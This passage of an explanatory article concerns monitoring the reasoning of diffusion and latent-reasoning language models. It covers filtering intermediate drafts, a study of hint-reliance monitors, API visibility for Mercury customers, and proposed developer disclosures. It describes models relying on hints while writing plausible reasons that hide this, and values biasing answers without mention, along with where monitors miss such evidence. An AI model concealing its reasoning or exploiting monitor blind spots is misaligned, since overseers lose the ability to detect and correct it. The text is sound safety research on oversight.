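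Most of those tokens would be repeats. The simplest filter records a position only when its leading candidate changes. In the ferry example, position 1 is "The" in all four steps and gets one entry, while position 8 goes from "late" to "low" to "high" to "low" and gets four. The filter would save more in a typical DiffusionGemma run, which has more steps, if most positions settle well before the end.

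Engels and colleagues also suggest leaving out candidates that resemble the finished text. In their tests on ordinary conversations, more than 85% of the likelier candidates resembled it. If the same share applied to the 100,000 tokens here, about 15,000 would remain. With the finished text included, the monitor would read about 21,000 tokens, a little over three times as many as in the finished text alone. Labels for each candidate's step and position would add to this total.

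However, this second filter could remove evidence a monitor needs, such as the 3 in the "Gold" example, which resembles the digits around it. Removing only exact repeats at the same position is safer. Having the monitor read the remaining record only when the finished text looks suspicious would save money, but it would miss cases where the evidence appears only in the drafts.

### Monitoring models that reason without text

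Some experimental models reason in vectors and write nothing until the answer. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small autoregressive model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two, called CODI and SIM-CoT, reasoned in a short series of vectors.

The prompt included a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The hints were always correct. A small model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer on its own, so if the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have detected reliance just by comparing the answer with the hint. Some models hardly responded to hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to do so.

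They compared several monitors trained on other data sets. These included a language model trained to detect reliance on the hint from text, and a probe that read the monitored model's internal activations at the answer. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the text was a rough translation of the vectors into tokens, made with the logit lens. The scores below are the probability that the monitor ranks a run that relied on the hint above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

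| Model | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Social questions, text | Social questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The type of question mattered more than whether the reasoning was in words or vectors. On math questions, a model that relied on the hint often calculated one number and then gave a different one as its answer. On GSM8K, the answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of runs that relied on the hint and 4% of the others.

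Reliance on the hint was harder to see in questions about everyday knowledge, because the models could write plausible reasons for whatever answer the hint suggested. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in those runs with reasoning from another question, which did not fit the answer, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

Translating the vectors worked much better for mathematics, where it often produced numbers from the calculation. For everyday questions it mostly produced unreadable fragments, and a decoder built for SIM-CoT kept repeating an uninformative phrase about "people".

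These results are encouraging for DiffusionGemma, whose vectors should be easier to translate. But they come from a model with one billion parameters that the researchers had trained to rely on one kind of hint. The high scores for the model that didn't reason also suggest that much of the evidence was in the question and the answer, whereas a monitor looking for a hidden plan would have to find it in the reasoning.

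### What Mercury's customers can see

Anyone can run DiffusionGemma and record what passes between its steps, but customers of a closed service can monitor only what the developer sends them. Mercury normally sends finished text, one block at a time. According to Inception Labs' *Streaming & Diffusion*, customers can also turn on a "diffusing" mode, in which Mercury 3 sends the full text at each intermediate denoising step. The company has offered this mode since it opened its API with Mercury Coder Small. Birnbaum wrote in *Introducing the Inception API* that customers don't pay for the noisy tokens.

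Inception presents the mode as a visual effect. The drafts are plain text, without the runner-up candidates or their probabilities. The documentation doesn't specify whether the mode also shows drafts of the reasoning.

Customers don't seem to have access to Mercury's full reasoning. Inception Labs' *Reasoning Efforts* explains how to choose among four levels of effort for Mercury 2 and 2.5, but not how to read their reasoning. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many companies' models, lists an option to receive a summary of Mercury 2's reasoning, which might omit what a monitor needs, but no option to receive the original text.

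Customers who monitor only a model's answers are likely to miss a lot. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect that a model's own values had biased its answer. For every model tested, monitors that saw only the response to the user scored much lower than those that read the chain of thought, because the models rarely mentioned the bias in their responses.

### What developers would publish

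Developers have reasons to keep raw reasoning private. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, and publishing a short list of measurements for everyone else. They don't discuss diffusion models, but their list could cover them with some additions, suggested in the last column:

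| Indicator | What developers would disclose | Possible addition for diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Canvas length, number of steps, and what passes between steps |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | A separate score for the drafts |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, such as rewording the reasoning to see whether performance drops | Tests that change a draft partway through a run |
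| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Results for reasoning that fits on one canvas |
| Uplift | How much better the monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone | How much the drafts add |

The naturalness score matches Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale, and it could be misleading for a diffusion model because the finished text may still be easy to follow after the model uses a number and then removes it. Emmons and colleagues' other scale, coverage, would be more useful because it measures whether any necessary steps are missing. Davies and Bearman considered a measure of coverage, which tied with naturalness in their ranking, but they chose naturalness as the more direct measure of readability.

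They also compared the list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish. All three fully report uplift and partly report the other four indicators, but they use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models. The comparison didn't include Inception.

In their post about DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues call for an audit like theirs whenever a new design does more of its computing in vectors. Davies and Bearman describe two other proposals that fit diffusion models well. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want developers who move away from written reasoning to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want developers to report opaque serial depth, with outside verification. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether the intermediate state counts as readable, so a developer would need to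 publish figures for both cases, with the evidence for choosing between them.
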